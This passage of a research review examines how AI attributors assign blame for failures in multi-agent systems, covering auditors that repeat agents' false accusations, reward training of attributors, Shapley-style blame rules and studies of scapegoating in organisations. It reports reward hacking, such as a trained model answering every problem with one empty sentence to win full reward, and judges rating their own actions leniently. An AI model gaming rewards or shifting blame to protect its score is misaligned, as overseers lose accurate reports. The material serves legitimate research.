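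However, the agent whose own company is at fault is also the one working at the faulty link. The defect appears in its incoming material, so even an agent with no interest in protecting anyone could easily blame an earlier link by mistake. Arslan checked this with runs in which one company owned the entire chain, leaving no other company to blame. For agents one step after the fault, accuracy still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on where the fault was. Splitting the chain among three companies hardly changed the results at matching positions, which suggests that the pattern came from the fault's position rather than company loyalty.

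The other explanation was that agents might assign blame by role, accusing the inspector when an inspection record is missing, wherever the fault entered. Arslan could test this because the type of missing document was random and had no connection to the faulty link. GPT-4.1 Mini's agents blamed link 1, the supplier of raw materials, for nearly everything, including paperwork that belonged to other links. They blamed it for 98% of missing dimensional inspection records, 97% of missing quality-control sign-offs and 88% of missing final release checks.

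The study doesn't settle why the agents single out link 1. Perhaps a missing record leaves no trace at the step where it should have appeared, so the agents assume it was missing from the start.

Simple rules can produce the same pattern. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) examines systems that answer a question through a series of searches, called hops. One diagnostic rule blames the earliest hop whose results give little support for the final answer. It blamed hop 1 in 96% of structural failures. Because an early search often works correctly without finding the final answer, the rule can blame it wrongly. In another set of runs in the paper, a diagnoser called Doctor-RAG correctly located 91% of the faults at hop 1 and none of those at hops 2 and 3.

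### Stronger auditors and a second domain

Arslan repeated the deletion with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the auditor and found similar gains of 38.3 and 25.9 points when the agents' suggestions were wrong. Arslan then used two stronger models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on about 200 runs for each combination. Another test used the original auditor on a software delivery chain, in which six vendors handle steps such as building, testing and security scanning.

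The table covers only the runs in which no agent had suspected the true link.

| Test | Agents' model | With the clause (%) | Without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as auditor | GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.0 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5 as auditor | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.0 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as auditor | GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.5 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as auditor | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.0 | 76.5 |
| Software delivery | GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.8 | 54.5 |
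| Software delivery | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.5 | 72.6 |

The wrong suggestion lowered accuracy in all six tests. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted it best, but still found the true link much more often without it. GPT-5 did worse than the smaller Qwen3-30B when the suggestion was removed, so more capable models aren't necessarily more independent.

The loss from deleting correct suggestions varied much more. With the stronger auditors, it was 30.0 and 17.5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini's reports but only 4.5 and 1.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5's, and those last two could be due to chance. In software delivery, there was no clear loss, perhaps because the auditor could find the fault from the remaining observations alone.

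Both environments are simulations, and the same model played all six agents in each run. Because the agents could share that model's biases, their agreement on link 1 was much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent investigators would be.

### Who makes the accusation

An accusation can be more persuasive when it comes from someone who sounds qualified. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical diagnosis in *ROUNDS*. Seven language models diagnosed 1,035 cases from the clinical evidence. They then received the same wrong alternative from either experienced clinicians or neighbours with no medical training, and could revise their diagnosis.

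Every model was less accurate with the clinicians' message, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. The two messages also differed in other wording, so the researchers ran a test on GPT-5-mini that changed only the description of the source. Its accuracy was 64.9% when the message was attributed to clinicians and 71.8% when it was attributed to neighbours.

When the models read the opinions of a panel of five clinicians, their accuracy also rose with the number who backed the correct diagnosis, even when the majority view stayed the same.

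If attributors behave the same way, an accusation from an orchestrator or verifier would do more damage than one from an ordinary worker, and an accusation repeated by several agents would do even more. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Arslan tested this, but an attributor that counts accusers could easily treat one error that spread through the system as several independent findings.

Research on cloud faults is consistent with this. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, a judge model labelled the reasoning errors in 3,073 diagnoses by open models. Diagnoses in which the model settled on one hypothesis too early were at least 45% less likely to be correct than the others. This is only a correlation, since difficult cases could cause both the early fixation and the wrong answers.

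Engineers at a truck maker have tried to use such suspicions while limiting their influence on the diagnosis. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) studied 12 past incidents with Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Six of the incident tickets included a theory about the cause. The researchers' system removes any theory from a ticket, keeps the observations, and shows the theory to only one of several analyst models, which must look for evidence both for and against it.

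In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp and in some repeated runs drove onto it. The person who filed the ticket had noticed the truck briefly exceed its speed limit and blamed the speed control. A model working alone followed that theory in all three of its hypotheses. The fault was in a different component, a gate that switched off the search for undrivable ground when the truck went too fast. The model missed it, but an analyst that knew about the speeding and had not seen the theory found it.

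In another incident, discarding the theories would have meant losing the explanation that both human experts gave top marks, because only the analyst assigned to the reporter's theory produced it.

The system can also go wrong because it ranks an explanation higher when several analysts agree on it, which is why it put the correct explanation of the ramp incident third. The study shows that both risks exist, but it covers too few incidents to show which is more common. The system named the faulty file among its top three hypotheses in 10 incidents, compared with 8 for the single model, and cost about nine times as much to run.

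### When the record points to an innocent component

A record can mislead an attributor without containing an explicit accusation. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied 64 failures caused by corrupted information in a system's shared memory. They applied the three attribution methods that Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced with Who&When.

One method blamed the language model in all 64 cases. A second blamed the model in 32 and the memory in the other 32, and the third gave an ambiguous verdict every time. In the log, the model produced a forbidden output and the memory entry looked like an ordinary company document. An organisation that trusted the first method would retrain a sound model and leave the corrupted memory in place, so the failure would recur.

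The experiment shows that a method can be consistently and confidently wrong when the true cause leaves nothing suspicious in the log. It can't show how well any of the methods distinguishes a bad memory from a bad model, because memory was at fault in all 64 cases and a method that always blamed memory would have scored 100%.

Someone could exploit the same weakness by arranging a record so that an innocent component looks responsible. Arslan acknowledges that knowing how blame gets lost between companies could help someone hide responsibility as well as establish it. Tamper-evident records can expose later changes, but they would also preserve an accusation that was false when an agent wrote it.

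### What training could change

None of the auditors in Arslan's study had been trained to assign blame or had a stake in the verdict. The results therefore show a tendency that might already be present in the model a developer starts with, but they don't show that training causes it.

Training could strengthen an attributor's tendency to repeat accusations. If the agents' suspicions are right in most of the training runs, the attributor can get much of its reward by repeating them. That would work fairly well for agents like those running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and badly for agents like those running on GPT-4.1 Mini. Labels from people who had believed the same accusations would make the problem worse.

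Training could also weaken the tendency to repeat accusations. Developers could include many runs in which an agent confidently accuses the wrong component but the documents show which one was at fault. An attributor that repeated the accusation would then lose reward. Fault-free runs with false alarms would give the attributor practice in blaming no component, much as false claims did in Qiao and colleagues' training. The deletion test could measure the effect by comparing how much a wrong suggestion lowers accuracy before and after training.

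Some improvement is possible without training. In BLADE, Guo and colleagues have a model check how each agent used the information it received. An agent that misread a correct source gets a different label from one that accurately passed on someone else's mistake. The final diagnosis can use these findings or depart from them, and any step can still be blamed. Arslan's auditor, by contrast, rarely considered a link that no agent had named.

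When these checks were added to a map of how steps depended on each other, step accuracy rose by 2.4 to 3.4 points on four sets of runs. But on natural failures, a finding that an agent had misused its source was weak evidence that the decision was the decisive error. In Who&When, only 11.9% of decisions with such a finding were the decisive error, compared with 5.2% of those without one. An attributor that blamed every step with a finding would therefore usually blame the wrong one.

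## When blame is used to repair or train the system

A developer who reads a wrong verdict can still check it. The risk grows when software acts on verdicts automatically, because a wrong one then changes the system, and the changed system produces the next set of failures.

The mildest way to act on a verdict is to turn it into advice for another attempt. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) runs a language model's plan in a simulator until the plan reaches an action that the rules forbid, then adds a correction of that action to the model's prompt as an example. Most of the benefit comes from the first 30 to 60 training problems. This kind of blame is hard to bias because the rules determine which action is blamed. It can still fall too late in the plan, since an earlier legal move may have led to a dead end.

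A team can also use a verdict to decide which component to rebuild or replace. If the verdict is wrong, the team wastes that work and the fault remains.

Reinforcement learning goes further and turns the verdict into a penalty, which makes the blamed agent less likely to repeat what it did. Over thousands of runs, misplaced penalties could train good behaviour out of an agent that was not at fault, even if nobody reads the verdicts.

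### A model that penalises its own mistakes

GRPO, the training method behind AgenTracer-8B, compares a group of attempts at the same task. In its basic form for agents, it gives every step of an attempt the same credit, and if all the attempts fail, it has nothing to compare. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *My FAULT* that in their early runs on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed in 59% to 64% of groups.

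Their method, FAULT, uses blame to fill this gap. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read finished runs and listed the errors in each, giving the type of error, the step and an exact quotation from that step. A program discarded any entry whose quotation did not appear in the listed step, and 95.4% of 14,484 entries passed. Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model to write the same kind of list about its own runs, and did not use the stronger model again.

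The next stage puts a price on each type of error. FAULT compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and estimates which types of error go with failure. A type that doesn't go with failure costs nothing. Each run then receives a total penalty $P$, which FAULT divides among the steps in the list:

$$\delta_t=P\,\frac{h_t}{\sum_r h_r}.$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the penalty for step $t$, and $h_t$ is the total weight of the errors reported at that step. Suppose the model reports a repeated search at step 6, with a weight of 0.4 (made up for this example), and a wrong object at step 9, with a weight of 1. Step 6 then gets 29% of the penalty and step 9 gets 71%. A cap on the total penalty keeps every successful run ranked above every failed one.

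The table shows results for a model with 4 billion parameters. GiGPO also compares steps taken in similar situations, and SEED trains on lessons drawn from finished runs. "Diagnosis first" means training started from the model that had already learned to write error lists, but used no penalties based on those lists.

| Method | ALFWorld tasks solved (%) | WebShop score | WebShop exact purchases (%) | Search questions (%) |
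|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3 | 67.8 | 55.1 | 39.7 |
| GRPO, diagnosis first | 71.6 | 82.2 | 66.4 | 45.7 |
| GiGPO, diagnosis first | 80.6 | 83.5 | 68.0 | 46.5 |
| SEED | 84.3 | 86.2 | 74.2 | 44.4 |
| FAULT | 91.0 | 88.5 | 71.5 | 43.8 |

FAULT did best on the long household tasks, where it beat plain GRPO by 41.7 points. But the "diagnosis first" version of GRPO achieved more than half of that gain without any penalty. On the search questions, which take at most four steps, the penalties did not help.

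FAULT also assigned blame much less accurately than its success rate might suggest. A separate judge model marked the decisive error in 300 failed runs, and FAULT put its heaviest penalty on that exact step in 82 of them. GiGPO did so in 21, and usually put it several steps too late. Before reinforcement learning began, the small model located the main error to within two steps 48% of the time, short of the 60% that Zhu and colleagues had set as their standard. A system can therefore improve a great deal even when the blame used to train it is often wrong, so its improvement is poor evidence that the blame was right.

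FAULT only partly protects against a model that habitually blames harmless steps. Its quotation check catches invented events, but a real quotation from a harmless step passes. The weights it gives to types of error offer more protection, because if the model reports a harmless behaviour equally often in successes and failures, the weight for that behaviour should fall towards zero. However, the model has access to the run's outcome when it writes the list of errors. If this leads it to report the behaviour more often after failures, the behaviour will look harmful. The weights also apply to types of error, so they can't correct a report that names the right type at the wrong step.

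### Blaming the first error in a team

FAULT trains a single agent, so there is no other agent to blame. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme for teams of agents. Its running example has a planner, a database agent that writes queries, and an analyst that interprets the results.

When the team succeeds, the scheme shares the reward according to how much each agent's presence improved the result. A failure leaves no reward to share, so a judge model instead reads the beginning of the trace and decides whether the run is still on track. The scheme blames the first message that changes the judge's answer from "OK" to "error". A second judge reviews the later messages and credits agents that tried to repair the damage, because a rule that blamed everything after the first error would penalize them.

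The blamed message is then paired for training with a better message for the same point in the run, taken from a correction or from a similar run that succeeded. Training makes the accused agent more likely to write the better message and less likely to write the blamed one.

To save time, the scheme looks for the first error by binary search, checking the middle of the trace and then the middle of whichever half remains. This can miss the first error if the team recovers from it. For example, a trace of eight messages might have an error at message 2, a repair at message 4 and a new error at message 7 that ruins the run. The trace is on track at messages 4 and 6, so the search returns 7, although the answer should be 2 under the scheme's own definition. Message 7 is the better answer here, since correcting message 2 would not have saved the run.

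The larger risk comes from the first judge. In the infant-formula case, a judge that relied on visible errors would call the run "OK" until the coding agent's program crashed. The training pair would then teach the coding agent to write a different program, and the web agent that had fetched the wrong file would learn nothing.

Yang and colleagues present the scheme as theory and leave experiments for later work. They prove that the shares of a successful reward add up to the whole, but they report no results on how often the scheme blames the right agent or whether teams trained this way improve.

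### How trained models exploit step scores

Researchers have experimented with a close relative of the attributor, the process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, usually in mathematics. A low score is much like blaming that step. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used two of these models as the only source of reward while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

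With a scorer from Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. Tiwari and colleagues then reworded the trained model's solutions to a new set of problems without changing the mathematics, and the average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The model before training had scored 0.246, so style accounted for 43% of the gain.

The second scorer, from Qwen, looks for the first wrong step. The model being trained learned to avoid wrong steps by not doing any mathematics. It answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 updates, and accuracy fell to zero.

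Tests on fixed text had given little warning that reinforcement learning would find the empty sentence. Both scorers gave nearly the same scores when the researchers reworded ordinary solutions. The researchers also attacked Qwen's scorer directly by searching for strings of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, but its average score fell, from 0.658 to 0.437 with the longest strings.

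These problems were very hard for such a small model, so it had little chance of getting the reward by solving them. A scorer might be more reliable when the model can find correct solutions.

In a team, the same pressure could produce a scapegoat even if the attributor started out unbiased. An agent penalised whenever the attributor blames it would learn to write messages that the attributor tends not to blame. The attributor would still have to blame some agent for each failure, so blame would shift to agents that write more plainly. Tiwari and colleagues trained a single model and did not test this.

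### What has reduced the exploitation

One remedy is to give the final result more weight than the steps. In Xie, Shi and colleagues' *CAPO* (2025), a general language model marks the wrong steps in a solution, and the training takes credit away from the words in those steps. When the researchers made that penalty too large, the model being trained padded its solutions with easy, correct steps. The solutions grew longer and earned more credit per word, but fewer reached the right answer.

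Xie and colleagues therefore gave the final answer more weight than the steps. With weights of 2 and 1, for example, a correct answer earns 2, reduced to 1 at any flawed step. A correct answer still always scores higher than a wrong one, and the step penalties only separate good solutions from better ones. CAPO did better than ordinary training on four mathematics benchmarks and three others.

They also collected several critiques of each solution. In the strictest version, a step loses credit only if every critique marks it as wrong. This is a good filter for random false accusations. If three independent critiques each wrongly mark a step 10% of the time, all three will do so only 0.1% of the time. But the same model writes all the critiques, so the filter would not catch a mistake that the model makes consistently.

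Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, tried to remove such habits from the scorer itself. In one example, a scorer gave 0.973 to a step claiming that a number was at least 5 and at most −5. They argue that scorers learn to reward features such as length and stock phrases because people tended to give high marks to training examples with those features.

Their method searches the scorer's internal activations for features that are more active in the wrongly praised steps. It then estimates the score with the feature present and with it absent, and averages the two:

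$$E[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(X)]=\sum_z E[Y\mid X,Z=z]\,P(Z=z),$$

where $X$ is the reasoning, $Y$ the score and $Z$ the unwanted feature. On two sets of mathematics problems, this led to fewer high scores for wrong steps and more correct final answers, while changing random features did little. Song and colleagues used the corrected scores to guide a step-by-step search for solutions and left the model that wrote the steps unchanged, so the method has not faced a model that is training against it.

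An attributor could apply the same correction to a crash message, but with more care. A crash sometimes causes a failure, whereas the length of a solution is unrelated to whether it is right. Averaging out the message's influence would therefore remove real evidence along with the bias.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to keep updating the evaluator as the trained model changes. FAULT does this, since the same model acts and diagnoses. A version with a fixed diagnoser solved 82.8% of the household tasks, compared with 91.0% for the full method, though the two also differed in other settings.

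### Paying for successful repairs

An attributor rewarded for matching labels learns to copy the labellers' mistakes. An alternative is to ignore the labels, repair whatever the attributor blames, and reward it when the repaired system succeeds. An attributor that blamed the coding agent for a harmless crash would then get no reward, because fixing the crash would not make the run succeed.

This removes the incentive to copy biased labels, but it doesn't guarantee honest blame, because repairing a component that did not start the problem can also make the run succeed.

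Suppose a system has a planner, a coder and a checker that reviews their work, and it fails 100 times. The planner started 50 of these failures and the coder started the other 50, but a stronger checker would have caught the mistake in time in 80 of the 100. An attributor that always blames the checker, without reading anything, is rewarded for 80 repairs.

Now suppose that another attributor always names the component it thinks started the failure. To be generous, assume that repairing the true origin always saves the run, and that repairing the wrong component never does. If the attributor is right with probability $q$, it earns $100q$, which exceeds 80 only when

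$$q>0.8.$$

If repairing the true origin works only 90% of the time, the attributor has to be right in more than 89% of cases to beat the constant accuser. If the repair works less than 80% of the time, even a perfect attributor earns less than the constant accuser.

Current attributors rarely reach that level on natural failures. AgentLocate, the method in *Who Broke the System?* (2026), names the right agent just over 50% of the time on average. GLM-5.2 with dependency maps reached 72.3% on Who&When. These figures come from other systems, so they are only a rough guide, but an attributor at either level would earn more reward in this example if it stopped trying to identify the true origin.

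A more capable attributor would do both. Suppose the trace shows where the failure started in 40 of 100 runs and leaves the planner and the coder equally likely in the other 60, and that the checker could have rescued 80% of each group. Naming the likeliest origin every time scores 40 + 30 = 70 on average. Naming the origin in the clear cases and the checker in the rest scores 40 + 48 = 88. The higher-scoring attributor reads the trace carefully but still blames the checker for 60 failures that started in the planner or the coder.

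Rewarding an attributor for successful repairs has another weakness if the attributor also writes the repair. A capable model could solve the task itself, put the solution into its advice and blame any component. A successful repair therefore doesn't prove that the diagnosis was correct. Two papers support this point, though both study critics of a single solution. In the simulations of *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a system with useful feedback but a weak ability to judge solutions could outperform one that judged better but gave no feedback. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that training a critic to be helpful requires separate care to preserve its ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

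A better rule would reward a repair only if no earlier repair would also have succeeded. This follows the definition of a decisive error, which picks the earliest correction that works. In the 80 runs that the checker could have rescued, an earlier correction to the planner or the coder would also have worked, so blaming the checker would receive no reward in any of the 100 runs. The rule requires more reruns, and it works only if whoever tests the earlier steps can find the corrections that would have saved the runs.

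### Whether the checker deserves the blame

Blaming the checker is clearly incorrect in 20 of the failures, because even a stronger checker would have missed the mistake. In the other 80, whether it is incorrect depends on what the checker was supposed to do.

If the component was supposed to catch this kind of mistake and had the information to do so, it failed by letting the mistake through, and TraceElephant's labellers would blame it for that. If it did everything its instructions asked, and "strengthening" it means giving it tests that nobody had built, whoever designed the system is responsible for the missing tests.

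Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use the example of a road accident to distinguish breaking a duty from being able to prevent the harm. One driver ignores a stop sign but could not have avoided the collision. The other keeps to the speed limit but would probably have avoided it by speeding. The second driver deserves more blame if we judge by consequences, but the first deserves more if we judge by duties.

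The case against the checker is weaker than the case against the second driver, because the checker is at most an additional culprit. The planner and the coder made the mistakes and could have prevented the failures by not making them, so they are at fault under both ways of judging.

The verdict against the checker is more useful for choosing a repair than for training. A developer who can make only one repair should choose the checker, because strengthening it would save 80 runs, while perfecting either the planner or the coder would save 50. But as a training signal, the verdict would penalise the checker 100 times, including 20 times for mistakes it could not have caught, and would never penalise the planner or the coder for their own mistakes. An attributor could avoid this confusion by reporting separately where the failure started and which component could have stopped it.

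### Rules for sharing blame

If several components could have prevented a failure, it seems natural to divide the blame among them. The best-known method is the Shapley value, from game theory. Each component's share is the improvement its repair adds when the components are repaired one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

In the 80 runs that the checker could have rescued, whichever of the checker and the true origin comes first gets the credit, so they split the blame equally. In the other 20, the true origin gets all the blame. The checker ends up with 40 of the 100 units, and the planner and the coder share the remaining 60. If the 80 runs divide evenly between them, each gets 30. So the checker can be the most blamed component under a rule designed to be fair, even though it originated none of the failures. Its 40 units are still far fewer than the 100 it would get from a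 constant accuser.

The Shapley value has a stranger defect as a training signal. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no blame rule, including the Shapley value, can have all four of these properties: the blame adds up to the team's whole shortfall, agents in equivalent positions get equal blame, an agent that makes no difference gets none, and an agent never gets more blame for acting in a way that improves the result while the others act as before.

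Their proof uses two agents, each of which chooses action 0, 1 or 2. The team earns nothing if both choose 0. It earns 2 if one chooses 0 and the other 2, or if both choose 2. Every other combination earns 0.9.

At first both agents choose action 0, and the team falls 2 short of the best possible result. Either agent could have fixed this alone by choosing action 2, so each gets a blame of 1. Then the first agent switches to action 1. The team now earns 0.9, and the shortfall drops to 1.1. The second agent gets no blame, because the team would earn 0.9 whatever that agent chooses, so the first agent gets all 1.1. By improving the team's result, the first agent has raised its own blame from 1 to 1.1.

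The Shapley value has the first three properties, so it cannot have the fourth. An agent trained only to reduce its Shapley blame would do best with action 2, which removes the shortfall. But if it had tried only actions 0 and 1, it would prefer 0, and the team would earn nothing again. The danger is smaller if the agent also receives the team's reward. Subtracting its blame from that reward gives −1 before the switch and −0.2 after it, so the agent still does better by switching.

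The table compares this with two other rules. Marginal contribution blames each agent for how much it alone could have improved the result. Average participation, which Triantafyllou and colleagues introduce, takes the improvement each possible group of agents could have made and splits it equally among the members who matter. The figures apply their formulas to the example.

| Rule | First agent, before and after | Second agent, before and after | Total blame, before and after |
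|---|---|---|---|
| Actual shortfall | – | – | 2.00 → 1.10 |
| Shapley value | 1.00 → 1.10 | 1.00 → 0 | 2.00 → 1.10 |
| Marginal contribution | 2.00 → 1.10 | 2.00 → 0 | 4.00 → 1.10 |
| Average participation | 1.00 → 0.73 | 1.00 → 0 | 2.00 → 0.73 |

Both alternatives reward the first agent for improving, but marginal contribution assigns blame totaling twice the initial shortfall, and average participation leaves a third of the later shortfall unassigned. Average participation's guarantee that better performance lowers blame also holds only if the same agents matter before and after the change.

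The defect also appeared in a simulation where two agents steered one figure across a grid and the second could override the first for a small penalty. The second agent performed best when it had an accurate model of the first agent's behavior. Marginal contribution and average participation assigned it the least blame in that case, but the Shapley value did not.

In another simulation, four agents had to coordinate. When improvement required at least two of them to change together, the marginal contribution method assigned no blame to any of them. Replaying a run with one correction at a time also misses such failures, because a run that needs two corrections has no single decisive error.

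Triantafyllou and colleagues also studied how to assign blame when the agents' behavior is known only from an estimate. Applying the Shapley formula to the estimate typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Assigning each agent the lowest blame consistent with what was known prevented this, but it also gave agents at fault too little blame and less reason to improve.

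### Judges that assess their own work

So far, only the reward has given the attributor a stake in which component it blames. It might also have a stake because it shares a model with one of those components or wrote the disputed step itself.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) finds that language models rate an action as safer and more correct when the conversation presents it as their own. The effect is strongest when the model acts and rates the action in the same turn. It is often much weaker when the model rates actions collected beforehand, so a test on stored examples can make a self-monitor look more impartial than it will be in use. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey of reward design, also lists self-preference among the known biases of feedback from AI models.

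This is stronger evidence of favouritism than Arslan's supply-chain study, because the action stays the same and only its apparent author changes. In Arslan's study, an apparent tendency to protect one's own company turned out to depend on where the fault was.

A lenient self-rating becomes scapegoating only when another component gets the blame. If an orchestrator investigates the failure of a plan it wrote and judges the plan too leniently, only the workers are left to blame. *Self-Attribution Bias* measures ratings of single actions, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

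In FAULT, a small model's own error reports determine its penalties, which could encourage self-serving blame. Zhu and colleagues anticipated this, and their training updates the model's actions but not the text of its diagnoses, so it doesn't directly reward reporting fewer errors. The small model reported 66% of the errors recorded by a stronger model at first, and 71% after training. This share should have fallen if the model were becoming more lenient, though the result comes from a single training run.

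### Scapegoating for a reward

There appears to be no published case of an attributor that learned to scapegoat other components because doing so increased its reward. Three cases come close. Xu and Gao's models learned to blame steps that were not at fault, but they did so by copying labels, with no reward to exploit. AgentForesight's single-stage model was trained with a reward and settled on an easy answer, but that answer was "safe", which blames nothing. Tiwari and colleagues found models exploiting a reward, but those were the models being judged, and the judge was not learning.

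This is weak reassurance, because few experiments have created the conditions in which a model could learn to scapegoat. FAULT gives its diagnoser no reward for its verdicts, and Yang and colleagues have not yet run their scheme. Researchers have trained attributors such as AgenTracer-8B with rewards that a model could partly earn by habitually blaming a convenient component, but they published accuracy scores, which can rise whether or not the model does this.

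## What research on organisations shows about convenient blame

Researchers have spent decades studying managers, boards and accident investigators, who can have reasons to blame the convenient party. Some of the habits researchers describe have close counterparts in a model trained to assign blame. Others depend on motives, such as protecting a career, that a model would have only if its reward supplied them.

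### Firing the manager

The owners of a losing team can't replace all the players mid-season, but they can replace the manager. The sociologists William Gamson and Norman Scotch, writing about baseball in 1964, called this ritual scapegoating. They argued that sacking the manager placates frustrated supporters but does little to improve results. A year earlier, Oscar Grusky had found that the worst baseball clubs sacked managers most often. He concluded that the sackings caused further disruption, according to *The 'ritual scapegoating' of coaches is rife in sport* (2026), a newspaper column on the site QOSHE.

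If Gamson and Scotch are right, a team should do no better after firing its manager than if it had kept him. Comparing results before and after the dismissal can't test this, because clubs fire managers during unusually bad runs, which tend to end anyway.

In *Effectiveness of In-Season Manager Changes in English Premier League Football*, Besters, van Ours and van Tuijl (2016) used bookmakers' odds to work out how many points each club was expected to win, then added up the gap between expected and actual points as the season went on. For each of 61 mid-season changes of manager, they looked for a moment in another season when the same club had a similar gap but kept its manager.

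Clubs won 0.21 more points per match after a change of manager than before it, and the gain was the same in matched cases where the manager stayed. For the 45 changes that were dismissals, the gain was 0.28, compared with 0.26 in the matched cases, a difference that could easily be chance. Some changes seem to have helped and others to have done harm, which the researchers attribute to highly unpredictable circumstances.

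In *Special ones*, Bryson, Buraimo and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with more data, from the top two divisions in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They did find some lasting improvement after dismissals when the club kept the new coach for 20 games, but that result is hard to interpret because clubs tend to keep coaches who win.

Some studies do find that a new coach improves results. Bryson and colleagues describe one in Danish football, where results improved only in home games and only at clubs that had chosen to fire someone. This suggests that some owners know when a change will help. In baseball, *Maybe The New-Manager Bounce Is Real After All*, by Paine, found gains beyond the expected recovery, but they were usually modest. Another baseball study that Bryson and colleagues cite hints that a dismissal can raise attendance rather than results. A new coach was associated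 with up to 1,000 extra spectators per game, on an average of a little under 31,000.

A developer who rewrites the accused agent's instructions and then sees the system succeed faces much the same problem as the owners, because agents vary from run to run and the system might have succeeded anyway. In that case, an attributor trained on successful repairs would be rewarded whichever component it had blamed. But the developer can rerun the failed task many times with the original instructions, whereas Besters and colleagues had to search other seasons for a rough match.

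### Bad managers and bad luck

Khanna and Poulsen (1995), in *Managers of Financially Distressed Firms*, compared firms that filed for Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganising a bankrupt company, with firms that performed better. Over the three years before the filing, managers in the two groups made very similar decisions, and on average investors did not see either group as destroying value. When the failing firms replaced their managers, share prices did not rise in response, even if the replacement came from outside the firm. Khanna and Poulsen conclude that managers blamed for financial distress are scapegoats.

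The share-price evidence is weaker than it looks, because investors can also take a dismissal as a sign that the firm is in worse trouble than they knew. That would lower the price even if the new manager is better. *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance* (Huson, Malatesta and Parrino, 2002) makes this point and cites a study of 197 firms that came out of Chapter 11 bankruptcy. Those that kept their old managers were more likely to file for bankruptcy again.

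Huson and colleagues also wrote down what scapegoating would look like in a firm's accounts. They treat performance in year $t$ as the manager's quality plus luck, $\pi_t=q_t+\varepsilon_t$, where luck averages zero and doesn't carry over. The expected change in the following year is then

$$E(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t\mid q_{t+1},q_t,\varepsilon_t)=(q_{t+1}-q_t)-\varepsilon_t.$$

Boards tend to fire managers after bad luck, when $\varepsilon_t$ is negative, so performance should improve afterwards even if the new manager is no better than the old one. If managers are scapegoats, firms that replaced them should improve no more than firms with equally poor records that kept theirs. If boards are removing bad managers, the firms that replaced them should improve more.

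The data supported boards' decisions to replace their chief executives. Firms' return on assets rose significantly, relative to similar firms, between the year before the change and three years after it. But the theory predicts larger gains when a board has removed someone for poor performance, and the gains after forced departures were not reliably different from those after voluntary ones.

Another test for scapegoating is whether chief executives lose their jobs over events they can't control. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, studied 3,365 departures between 1993 and 2009 and found that dismissals were more common when the whole industry did badly. A fall from the 90th to the 10th percentile of industry performance doubled the probability of dismissal.

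Fee, Hadlock and colleagues dispute this kind of finding in *Luck and CEO Turnover*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They studied almost all departures of chief executives from listed American firms since 1990, and found that industry performance affected dismissals only under a particular combination of research choices. One was relying on press reports to decide which departures were dismissals. Reporters may call a departure forced because they already believe chief executives take the blame for bad years. Many departures that did not look forced also followed poor results, and the executives had poor job prospects afterwards.

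This dispute closely parallels the problem of biased labels in failure attribution. The boards' decisions are the same in both analyses, but they look like scapegoating under one set of labels and like reasonable judgement under the other. A model trained on the press labels would learn something about what reporters believe as well as what boards do. Similarly, an audit that treats biased labels as the truth can find bias in an attributor that has none, or miss it in one that has learned the labellers' habits.

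### Where investigators stop looking

Accident investigators have to decide how far back to trace causes. Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, argues that the causes they find depend on a pragmatic rule for when to stop. The Human Diver's *Stop Rules* (2026), a blog post on diving safety, retells Rasmussen's example of someone saying that a short circuit caused a house fire. Listeners accept this where wooden houses with open wiring are common, but in places where most houses are brick, they ask why the fuse didn't blow.

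Investigators often stop when they reach something they can fix. For *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 accident investigators in Sweden. Many investigations ended at the level of "preventable causes", where a practical remedy was available. The study relies on investigators' descriptions of their own work, so it can't show how often stopping there led them to the wrong cause.

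The labels that Zhang, Wang and colleagues produced for AgenTracer have the same bias towards faults that someone knows how to fix, because a replay label can only fall on a step that DeepSeek-R1 managed to repair. But AgenTracer's procedure has to rerun the system before it accepts a step as the cause, while an investigator can write a recommendation without knowing whether it would have prevented the accident.

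A label convention also resembles a stopping rule for the search for causes. *Perspectives on Human Error*, an essay on how people explain failures, reports that in aviation, industry, transport and medicine, this search tends to stop at the person closest to the accident who could have prevented it. The definition of a decisive error instead points to the earliest action that could have prevented the failure.

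In the infant-formula case, that definition puts the blame on the wrong download at step 2. An investigator working backwards from the wrong answer might stop at step 11, where evidence of the wrong date appeared, and blame whichever agent failed to act on it. Neither rule is biased in itself, but each regularly puts the blame on a different kind of component.

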